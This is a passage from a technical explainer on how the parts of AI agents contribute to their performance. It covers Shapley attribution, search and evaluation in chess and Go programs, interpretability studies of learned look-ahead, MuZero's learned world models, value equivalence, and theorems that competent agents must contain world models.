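| Evaluator first | 70 | 20 |
| Average | 40 | 50 |

The averages add up to 90, the agent's full success rate. For a system with *n* parts, the share of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v is the system's performance with only those parts. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before part *i*. With two parts it is always one half.

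The figures of 40 and 50 depend on three conditions that Shapley chose. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total and that parts that never make a difference get no credit. Symmetry means that parts with interchangeable roles get equal shares. Linearity means that if a payoff is the sum of smaller payoffs, each part's share is the sum of its shares in those.

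Linearity lets us split the agent's 90 points into 10 that need only the predictor, 20 that need only the evaluator, and 60 that need both. The predictor gets the 10 and the evaluator gets the 20 under efficiency. The two parts share the 60 equally under symmetry, so the predictor gets 10 + 30 = 40 points in total and the evaluator gets 20 + 30 = 50.

Someone could instead divide the 60 in proportion to what each part achieves alone, which would give totals of 30 and 60. Both splits are consistent with all four success rates, so no further experiment on the agent could decide between them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that game theorists have called the linearity condition "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. *Feature Importance* (2023), which examines Shapley values in statistics, questions why importance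 should add up when variables interact, and why every incomplete model should count. Likewise, an agent's designers may not care how an evaluator performs without a predictor.

The Shapley value is an average, so it also hides differences that matter to a designer. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model: tools, planning, memory, reasoning instructions and reflection on its own work. For a small Llama 3.1 model from 2024, tools had a Shapley value of 0.177 on questions that require combining several facts, scored from 0 to 1. Some of that credit is for being able to answer at all, because the tools included the command for submitting an answer.

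In this experiment, adding the reasoning instructions to tools alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217. Adding the same instructions to an agent with tools, planning and reflection raised it from 0.160 to 0.254. The Shapley value for reasoning instructions, 0.028, matches neither change. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 but raised a larger Llama model's score by the same amount. Most of these figures come from single runs. Over ten runs, reflection lowered the small model's score by an average of 0.040.

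A formula that gave each part a fixed effect, with no interactions between parts, accounted for about 92% of the variation among the small model's 32 scores. Most of that 92% came from whether the agent had tools.

### Contribution during training and at the time of use

Some parts contribute to a system's competence mainly during training. Suppose a game-playing program searches before each move during training, and the learning algorithm adjusts the program's policy network to favor the moves the search chose. After many games, the network can find many of those moves immediately. The program might then win the following shares of its games.

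| | Search during play | No search during play |
|---|---|---|
| Search during training | 90% | 80% |
| No search during training | 60% | 40% |

Removing search from the finished program lowers its win rate by only 10 points. But a program that never searched, even during training, wins 40% of its games, so search accounts for a difference of 50 points. Forty of those points remain when search is removed after training, because the network's weights already contain what it learned from the search. Similarly, the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates plays without searching, but Stockfish produced those estimates by searching.

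A reward model can have a similar hidden influence. Developers typically use it to train a language model and then leave it out of the released system, so nobody can measure its contribution by removing it from that system. Yet the language model might have behaved very differently without that training.

To measure what a part contributes to training, researchers have to train the system again without it, as Hamrick and colleagues did for several uses of search in MuZero. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the remaining parts can learn to compensate for the missing one. The experiment therefore measures how much the design depends on the part, while removing the part from a finished system measures how much that particular system relies on it.

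### Parts that fit each other, and tests that don't need them

A part trained alongside others may perform badly with different ones, even if it is good. An evaluator learns mostly from the situations its own policy reaches, so its scores for unusual situations may be inaccurate. A search method that explores those situations will then make bad choices, as Hamrick and colleagues found when they gave MuZero a search that ignored its policy prior. A drop in performance after a part is removed or swapped can therefore reflect a poor fit among the parts now in place, as well as the loss of what the original part did.

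Using the same partner in every comparison does not fully solve this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that developing their heuristics with PUCT biased the heuristics toward working well with it.

A part can also look unimportant because the test does not need it. A route planner's traffic forecasts would seem worthless in a trial where every road is clear. In Liu's experiment, reflection had a Shapley value of only 0.004 on the fact-combining questions but 0.065 on math problems. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning, including some that seem to. The engineering guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that an ablation measures a part's contribution on one benchmark and does not show that the part would help on another.

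The choice of opponent can matter as much as the choice of task. Some of Li and colleagues' programs had a component that guessed an opponent's hidden cards or dice. The researchers had selected this component in matches against particular opponents. Its guesses made the programs easier for a perfect opponent to exploit. In one poker game, replacing a default component with the new one raised the amount that such an opponent could gain from 0.91 to 1.21.

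Comparing different systems has a similar limitation, which Lewontin identified in genetics. Genes may account for little of the variation in a trait because they hardly affect it, or because everyone in the population has the same relevant genes. Similarly, if every chess program in a tournament had the same excellent evaluator, differences in search might explain the whole ranking, even though removing the evaluator would make every program play badly.

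## Board games with known rules

In Go and chess, programmers can write the rules into a program. The rules determine which position each move leads to, so they are a perfect world model. They also determine who has won, so the program has an exact reward function. The program still has to estimate the value of unfinished positions and decide which moves to examine. Strong programs differ mainly in how they do this and in how much they search.

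The rules do not determine which legal move the opponent will choose. A program usually assumes that the opponent will choose the move the program itself rates best for the opponent. An error in evaluation therefore also causes an error in predicting the opponent.

Researchers compare programs using Elo ratings, which they calculate from game results. A player rated 200 points above another should score about 75% against it, and a 400-point lead should give about 91%. Only rating gaps within one group of players are meaningful, so a Go rating can't be usefully compared with a chess rating.

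### Alpha-beta and heuristic pruning

A chess program traditionally chooses its move by *minimax*. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward, assuming that each side picks its best option.

*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same answer as a full search while examining fewer positions. Suppose a program is comparing moves A and B and looks one reply ahead. The opponent's two replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 2. Since the opponent can choose that reply, B is worth at most 2, which is less than A, and the program can skip the other replies to B. The method is named after two limits that the program tracks as it searches. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to.

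With *b* legal moves in each position, a full search *d* moves deep has to score b^d final positions. Alpha-beta reduces this to about b^(d/2) if the program always examines the best move first. The program still has to check every move for one side, but only one reply to each, because one good reply is enough to reject an inferior move. The number of branches therefore alternates between *b* and 1 from level to level. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a full search eight moves deep, counting both players' moves, scores 30⁸ positions, or about 656 billion. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta scores 2 × 30⁴ − 1, or about 1.6 million. With perfect ordering, a program can therefore search about twice as deep in the same time.

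The order in which the program tries moves is a policy prior. A bad order makes alpha-beta search slower, and in the worst case the search prunes nothing, but the order never changes the value the search returns.

Heuristic pruning can change that value. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several heuristic pruning rules in the 2016 version of Stockfish, which won that year's main computer chess championship.

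| Method | What it assumes | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta | Nothing beyond minimax itself | Never, compared with a full search to the same depth |
| Null-move pruning | If a side would be winning comfortably even after passing, a real move would be at least as good | In *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes things worse |
| Futility pruning | One move can change the evaluation only by a limited amount | When a move changes it by more |
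| Reduced depth | Moves that look unpromising need less searching | When such a move pays off later |

Even alpha-beta is exact only relative to the evaluator, so it can return the wrong move if the evaluator misjudges the positions where the search stops. In 2016, Stockfish's evaluator was a weighted sum of handcrafted features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It was reliable only in quiet positions, so the program kept searching through captures and checks before applying it.

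### AlphaZero's tree search

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Within months, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

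Both programs use one neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each move, which serves as the policy prior, and an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The network guides a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of positions through repeated simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest total of average value so far plus an exploration bonus. It repeats this until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
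2. *Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree and stores the network's prior for each legal move.
3. *Evaluation.* It takes the network's estimate of the result. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played quick games to the end from there, but AlphaGo Zero does not.
4. *Backup.* It returns along the path, adding one visit to each move and including the new estimate in each move's average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

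The selection rule picks the move *a* that maximizes

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the move's average value, P(a) is its prior, N(a) is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all the moves, and c is a constant. The bonus is large for moves that the network favors and shrinks as the program visits them.

Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
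|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

The program follows B, although B's prior is much lower than A's. If this simulation ends in a bad position worth −0.7, B's average falls to −0.2 and its total to −0.06, so the next simulation goes back to A.

A low prior can also prevent a move from getting any visits. With a prior of 0.001, an unvisited move's bonus is only 0.04 even after 1,600 simulations. If another move keeps a higher total, the search never tries the unlikely one, so the learned policy acts as a pruning heuristic. During training, the program adds random noise to the priors so that it sometimes explores such moves.

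After the last simulation, the program chooses a move according to the visit counts. When the game is over, training adjusts the network to minimize

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and p(a) is the network's prior for that move. The first term trains the evaluation on the winners of real games. The second trains the policy to imitate the search. If the network gave a move a prior of 10% and the search gave it 70% of the visits, training raises the prior. The next search starts from better guesses and better evaluations, so it usually finds better moves, which the network then learns in turn.

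In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero's network took much longer to evaluate each position, but its evaluations were more informative and it directed the search toward fewer moves.

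Silver and colleagues also measured the network's effect on playing strength by training four networks on the same Go games and giving each the same search. Switching to a more modern network design added over 600 Elo. Combining the policy and the evaluation into one network added about 600 more. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately, but it played better because it evaluated positions better and ran faster.

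### What search adds to a trained network

A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. It rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its raw network, which played the move with the highest prior probability without searching, rated 3,055, so search during play added 2,130 points. The raw network was still almost as strong as the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which rated 3,144 with search on 176 processors.

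Ruoss and colleagues ran a similar comparison in chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method with improved networks.

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela's lead | 515 | 426 | 388 |

"Value alone" still searches one step ahead, which runs the network some 20 or 30 times per move, while the policy runs it only once. The value column's advantage therefore doesn't show that the value output encodes more chess knowledge than the policy does.

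Leela's network with one step of look-ahead (2418) was almost as strong as AlphaZero's network with 400 simulations (2470), so a better network replaced nearly all the benefit of a deeper search here. Starting from AlphaZero's policy, switching to Leela's network adds 515 points and adding search adds 693, but doing both adds 1,081, less than the sum of 1,208. Even so, adding search to Leela's policy gained 566 points, enough to score about 96% against the policy alone.

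### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. It also scored 2299 in the researchers' tournament, about level with Leela's policy alone.

This network plays without searching, but its training labels came from Stockfish's searches. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each training position, producing 15.3 billion labels. These searches would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. Memorization can't explain the network's strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

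The network did not fully match its teacher, Stockfish. With the same 50 milliseconds per move, Stockfish rated 2711 in the tournament, 412 points above the network. Doubling the network's size from 136 million parameters had added only 40 points.

A better network design was far more efficient. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a network of 243 million parameters that rated 2347 from its policy alone, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. They designed it around the way chess pieces move, so that information could pass easily between squares on the same diagonal, for example. Its training data came from 500 million games that an earlier version of Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Choosing moves by value instead of policy raised the rating by only 38 points and took about 20 times the computation.

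### Look-ahead inside the network

A program without a search procedure might still look ahead inside its network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested this in Leela's policy network on difficult puzzles. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them. The researchers altered its activity on the square where the player should move next, after the opponent's reply, and this changed its choice of the present move unusually often. They also found a component that carries information from that future square back to the square of the present move. A simple classifier predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

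Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces in a chess network of the fifth and seventh moves in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was faint. The network also represented alternative lines, and when Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, it often switched to the other. Both experiments used puzzles that require looking ahead and that the network had solved, so they don't show how much the network relies on look-ahead in ordinary positions.

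In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues traced the computation through a whole Leela network. They approximated its layers with simpler ones in which only a few features are active at a time. Many of these features are recognizable, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They then suppressed features one by one to see how each affected the probability of each move. The 100 most influential features for the network's first choice overlapped with those for its second choice by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly favored one move. This suggests that the network works on candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas a tree search follows one line at a time. The researchers also recovered the look-ahead that the 2024 experiments had found.

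One of their examples shows that this internal calculation can be unreliable. White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91.7%, though that pawn had no obvious connection with the checkmate. Suppressing the feature that detected the pawn had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network had given too much weight to defense. A one-step search would have avoided this mistake, because it can use the rules to determine with certainty whether a move gives checkmate.

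Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that such mistakes are common and often follow successful look-ahead. They read off the move that Leela's policy would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move appeared at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these positions. The later layers had shifted toward safer play, and 87% of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice.

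To test whether this shift was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to reduce its response to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. But in a more general set of puzzles, the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than undo the override. It also caused some new mistakes.

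The fault was specific to the policy. In 97% of the lost puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chose. This fits Ruoss and colleagues' results, in which Leela solved 88.6% of puzzles with its policy alone and 95.9% with its value output and one step of look-ahead. The training objective was not at fault either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, an average of 93% of its visits went to the right move. The network had probably learned a pattern that works in most games and applied it to positions where the pattern fails.

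### How far search and evaluation substitute for each other

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search can be replaced by additional training in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at many stages of training, and tested a selection of the 9×9 networks with searches of 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. A program that needed to search 450 positions per move would need only 30 with ten times as much training, and 2 with a hundred times as much.

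Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than this. The paper's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise. But training is done once and search is repeated at every move, so extra training makes more sense for a program that will play many games.

The exchange rate holds only down to a search of one position, because search can't be reduced any further. The Hex boards were also small enough for the best programs to play perfectly, and training used search throughout. Jones notes that the results might differ for other games.

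Li and colleagues ran a broader test in September 2026. In several games, they compared a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning with heuristics that language models had written as code, testing each with and without search. The table gives average scores, with ranges covering searches of 100 to 1,600 simulations.

| Game | Network against code, neither searching | Network with search against network alone | Code with search against code alone | Network against code, both searching |
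|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 81.1–99.6% | 57.3–97.1% | 0% |
| Go, 9×9 | 0.7% | 65.1–77.6% | 83.9–93.8% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Hearts | 52.3% | 50.4–56.1% | 44.9–50.5% | 53.9–59.7% |

In Hex and Go, search made both versions much stronger, but the written code still won nearly every game when both sides had the same amount of search. These matches therefore don't show how much more search the weaker network would have needed to catch up.

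The written code was weak by expert standards. With 1,600 simulations, it scored only 9.6% in 9×9 Go against KataGo, a leading Go program, even when KataGo played directly from its network. Li and colleagues conclude that search "cannot compensate for missing evaluation knowledge". This holds for the search budgets they tried. With unlimited time, a program could follow every line to the end of the game and would need only the final result to evaluate it.

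In one set of their Hex programs, a little search made play worse. The policy's rules favored the center, but the evaluator measured how many more pieces each side needed to connect, and it scored central and edge squares the same if both lay on a shortest path. With 100 simulations, the searching program scored only 11.5% against its own policy, because the search replaced a good preference with a crude evaluation. It scored 59% at 800 simulations and won every game at 1,600. By then the search was deep enough to find forks, where the opponent can block only one of two connections.

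Search corrects an evaluator when it reaches positions that are easier to judge than the current one. The simplest case is a checkmate one move away. Search helps much less with a *fortress*, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, set one up against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its position at +7, which normally means a certain win. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' network, without any search, put the probability of a draw at 76%. Looking further ahead did not help Stockfish because the positions at the end of each line were still fortresses, and its evaluator misjudged those too.

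In Hearts, the rules are known but players can't see each other's cards, so a program has to guess the hidden cards before it can simulate a game. Searching gave the written code no consistent advantage. In some of Li and colleagues' programs, the simulated opponents acted as if they could coordinate against the player's hidden hand, which real opponents could not do. Known rules are a perfect world model only when the program also knows the current state. MuZero uses a learned model inside its search instead of the rules.

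The strongest chess programs still combine a good evaluator with a large search. According to the Stockfish team, version 16.1 removed the last of the handcrafted evaluation in 2024, leaving only neural networks. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second. Leela uses a much larger network and searches far fewer positions.

Both programs continue to gain from better evaluation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 Elo to Leela and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. A major release of a leading program rarely gains more than 50 Elo. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, and its developers say it still consistently takes first place in championships. They trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.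 They also removed a smaller, faster network that had handled some of the evaluation, because it performed poorly in some positions.

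## Learned world models: MuZero and after

Outside board games, programmers usually can't write down exact rules for what each action leads to. A program that plays a video game, for example, receives only the screen and the score. To search ahead, it first has to learn what its actions do.

DeepMind's MuZero learns such a model and then searches with it, much as AlphaZero searches with the rules of chess. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested it on three board games and 57 Atari games. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record for average score on the Atari games.

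### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero learns three functions. The *representation* function turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of a game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and an action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and produces a policy prior and a value. To search, the program applies the representation function once and then applies the dynamics function to one imagined action at a time, without ever producing a picture of a future screen.

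For training, the program takes a recorded stretch of play and runs its model through the same actions for five steps. At each step, training reduces the sum of three errors:

ℓ(u, r) + ℓ(z, v) + ℓ(π, p)

Here u is the actual reward and r is the predicted one. As in AlphaZero, training fits the value v to the final result z of a board game, and the policy prior p to the search's visit shares π. In Atari, z is instead the actual reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that.

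MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the hidden state with the next observation, so the model can ignore a cloud that drifts across the screen and never affects the score. The dynamics function serves as a world model, but the reward function determines what it learns to represent.

MuZero's learned model was good enough for very deep search in Go. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, yet it kept up with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, even when both had 10 seconds. In Atari, extra search during play helped only slightly, and the benefit leveled off at about 100 simulations. The policy prior played well there even without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate, and that the policy had already absorbed the benefits of search.

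Search was still important for learning Atari games. In Ms. Pacman, a maze game, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, and it scored much higher with more simulations. A version that learned a value for each action directly and never searched learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### Search during training and search during play

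Hamrick and colleagues separated three ways MuZero uses search. During training, search produces the targets that the policy learns to imitate. It also chooses the agent's actions, which determine the situations the agent learns from. During testing, search can again choose the agent's actions.

The researchers trained versions with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They scored each version on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero. The table gives medians across the tasks.

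| Training targets | Actions during training | Actions at test time | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5% |
| One-step look-ahead | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Policy prior | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Using search to produce better training targets added 21.8 points, and using it to choose better training actions added 20.0. Doing both added 43.6, so the two benefits hardly overlapped. Search at test time added only another 9.7 points. These are differences between medians, and the effects varied widely between tasks. Search at test time was crucial in Acrobot and Go, while performance in Hero and Minipacman was best when search was used only to choose training actions.

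The weakest version, at 46.7% strength, still used the model to look one step ahead, so the experiment measures the value of searching further, not the value of having a model. The search rarely had to go deep. With the search tree limited to two steps during training, the policy still reached reasonable strength in Sokoban and Go, the two games that seem to need the most planning.

### Why a true simulator helped so little

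Hamrick and colleagues had trained MuZero agents search with the true simulator instead of the learned model on the seven tasks other than Go. This raised the score by a median of only about 2 points over the standard agent, which suggests that errors in the learned model were not holding MuZero back much. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator revealed hidden information. With the learned model, increasing the search to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because small errors built up along the imagined sequences.

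They then replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action one step ahead, then every pair of actions, and so on, without using the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations were enough to try each one and pick the action with the highest value. This agent played substantially worse than the policy prior alone.

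The simulator supplied exact transitions, so the errors had to come from the value function, the only learned part that this search used. Its estimates are less reliable for states reached by actions that the policy rarely takes, because such states seldom appeared in training. Suppose the policy's preferred action is worth 0.8 and the other four are each worth 0.2. If the value function overestimates just one of those four by 0.7, breadth-first search chooses it. MuZero's usual search would rarely visit that action because its prior is low.

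This is a fault in evaluation. It lies in the value function, which predicted reward poorly where it had little data, and not in the reward function.

Hamrick and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator helped more when the agent had trained on fewer mazes, but scores leveled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes. Scores began to fall when the search exceeded 125 simulations with the learned model, but only at 3,125 with the simulator. Perfect prediction therefore postponed the decline, but the agent still depended on a value function and a policy prior that did not fit the new mazes.

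### How accurate the learned model is

In these experiments the value function could compensate for a weak model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined the model more directly, using 80 MuZero agents trained on three tasks with no randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually produced.

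The model's predictions for the agent's own behavior were highly accurate one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. Across all possible sequences of four actions (eight for the pole task), the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

Errors of this kind limit how much an agent can improve by planning, because planning can find a better policy only if the model gives it a higher value than the current one. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training made large errors in evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later.

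He and colleagues then tested how well the model supported search. They removed the value function from the search and estimated each position's value by playing random actions inside the model, so that the search relied more on the model.

| Task | Learned model, no policy prior | Learned model with policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the prior alone |
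| Spacecraft | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

In the pole and spacecraft tasks, the gain over the prior was still much smaller than with the true model. The policy prior therefore saves time and also steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model's predictions are more accurate.

The value function probably explains why model errors seem to matter more here than in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment, where a true simulator brought a 2-point gain. There, the model had to forecast only until the value function took over. In the experiment by He and colleagues, it had to forecast up to 16, 128 or 32 steps of random play, depending on the task, which gave errors much more room to build up.

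He et al. speculate that the model may help MuZero mainly by improving the network's internal representation of policies and values, and less by letting it plan.

### Value equivalence

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" now covers everything from simple transition models to video generators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise account of what a model can leave out.

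Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, which is one round of value calculation. It starts with any function v that assigns a number to each state and computes a new number for each state:

T v(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

The Bellman update for a policy π resembles the one-step decision rule, but it averages over the actions π would take instead of picking the best one. Repeating the update many times gives the policy's true value function. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

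Suppose a robot can take a fast route or a slow route to its charger. The fast route earns a reward of 1, but half the time the robot knocks over and breaks a vase. The slow route earns nothing and leaves the vase intact. Future reward from the charger is worth 10 whether or not the vase is broken, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With the true model, the fast route is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 10. A model in which the vase never breaks gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the two models are equivalent for this calculation.

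Now the designers change the reward function so that ending up with a broken vase is worth only 6.

| Model | Reward function | Fast route | Slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Old | 10 | 9 | Fast |
| Vase never breaks | Old | 10 | 9 | Fast |
| True | New | 8.2 | 9 | Slow |
| Vase never breaks | New | 10 | 9 | Fast |

The robot with the simplified model keeps taking the fast route and breaking vases because its model doesn't predict the broken vases. The reward function is correct, though someone watching might conclude that the robot doesn't care about vases or that the designers got the new penalty wrong. An agent that stored its expected visits to every state, as in the successor representation, could have calculated the new values immediately. This robot has to experience broken vases under the new reward before it can learn to predict them.

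Leaving things out of a model also has advantages, because a small model trained to predict everything may use its capacity on details that don't matter. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict transitions accurately, on simple tasks such as navigating four rooms and catching a falling object. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had to be very small.

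In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues considered models that give the correct value function for every policy under one reward function. Many models can satisfy this condition, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. Such a model can predict anything about an irrelevant feature, like the background of an image.

MuZero is designed to learn a model of this kind, but it isn't guaranteed to, and results from He and colleagues show that it falls short in practice. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a theoretical reason as well. Even when fully optimized, the MuZero training objective, as researchers normally use it, does not always produce the correct model and value function. They propose corrections to it.

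*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* reports a realistic case of a network dropping a detail, using a simulated jet engine. The engine slowly wears out, while dirt builds up on its parts and masks the wear. An agent can clean off the dirt. A network trained only on reward tracked the dirt, which the agent had to react to, and discarded information about the wear. A network trained to predict its sensor observations did the reverse. The researchers got better results by training a network on observations first, freezing it, and then training a policy on top. This policy earned as much reward as one trained entirely on reward, and the network kept more information about wear.

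### Why agents with many goals need a world model

All this seems to conflict with Richens and colleagues' proof that an observer can recover an accurate world model from the choices of an agent competent at many goals.

The recovery method works like a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. An observer asks the agent to push the door ten times and choose whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. The agent signals its choice with its first action. For k = 6, "more than 6" succeeds 65% of the time, so a competent agent chooses it. For k = 7, "at most 7" succeeds 62% of the time, so the agent switches. The observer can infer from the switching point that the door opens on roughly two thirds of pushes, without the agent having to state a probability.

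Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in each recovered probability P is then at most

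√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even if the agent often fails. The earlier bound of about 0.11 for an event with even odds assumed 51 sub-goals and 90% of the best possible success rate. The bound would be the same for an agent that achieved only 10% of the best possible rate on goals with 451 sub-goals.

The error bound is loose for rare events. With 51 sub-goals and δ at 0.1, the bound for an event with a probability of 1% is about 2.1 percentage points, more than twice the probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because they need to know only which action is most likely to work now, not how likely it is to work.

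In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that were competent only on average and failed badly at some goals. Nayebi (2026) proved results for such agents in *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

| | Richens and colleagues | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Close to the best possible on every goal up to a given length | Close to the best possible on average over a set of test goals |
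| Policy | Deterministic | May choose at random |
| What the agent can see | Everything | Everything, or only part of the state |
| Conclusion | Each transition probability is recoverable within a bound | The average error is bounded, or, if the agent sees only part of the state, its memory must preserve the distinctions needed for prediction |

When part of the state is hidden, an observer can't always recover the true transition probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms may produce the same observations. Nayebi shows that the agent still has to remember enough to tell apart histories that lead to clearly different futures on the tests. For example, a robot that will later have to bet on whether a vase is broken has to remember whether it heard a crash behind it.

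*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem in a similar direction. It also narrows the required range of goals to those that combine only two different sub-goals.

### Why the two results are compatible

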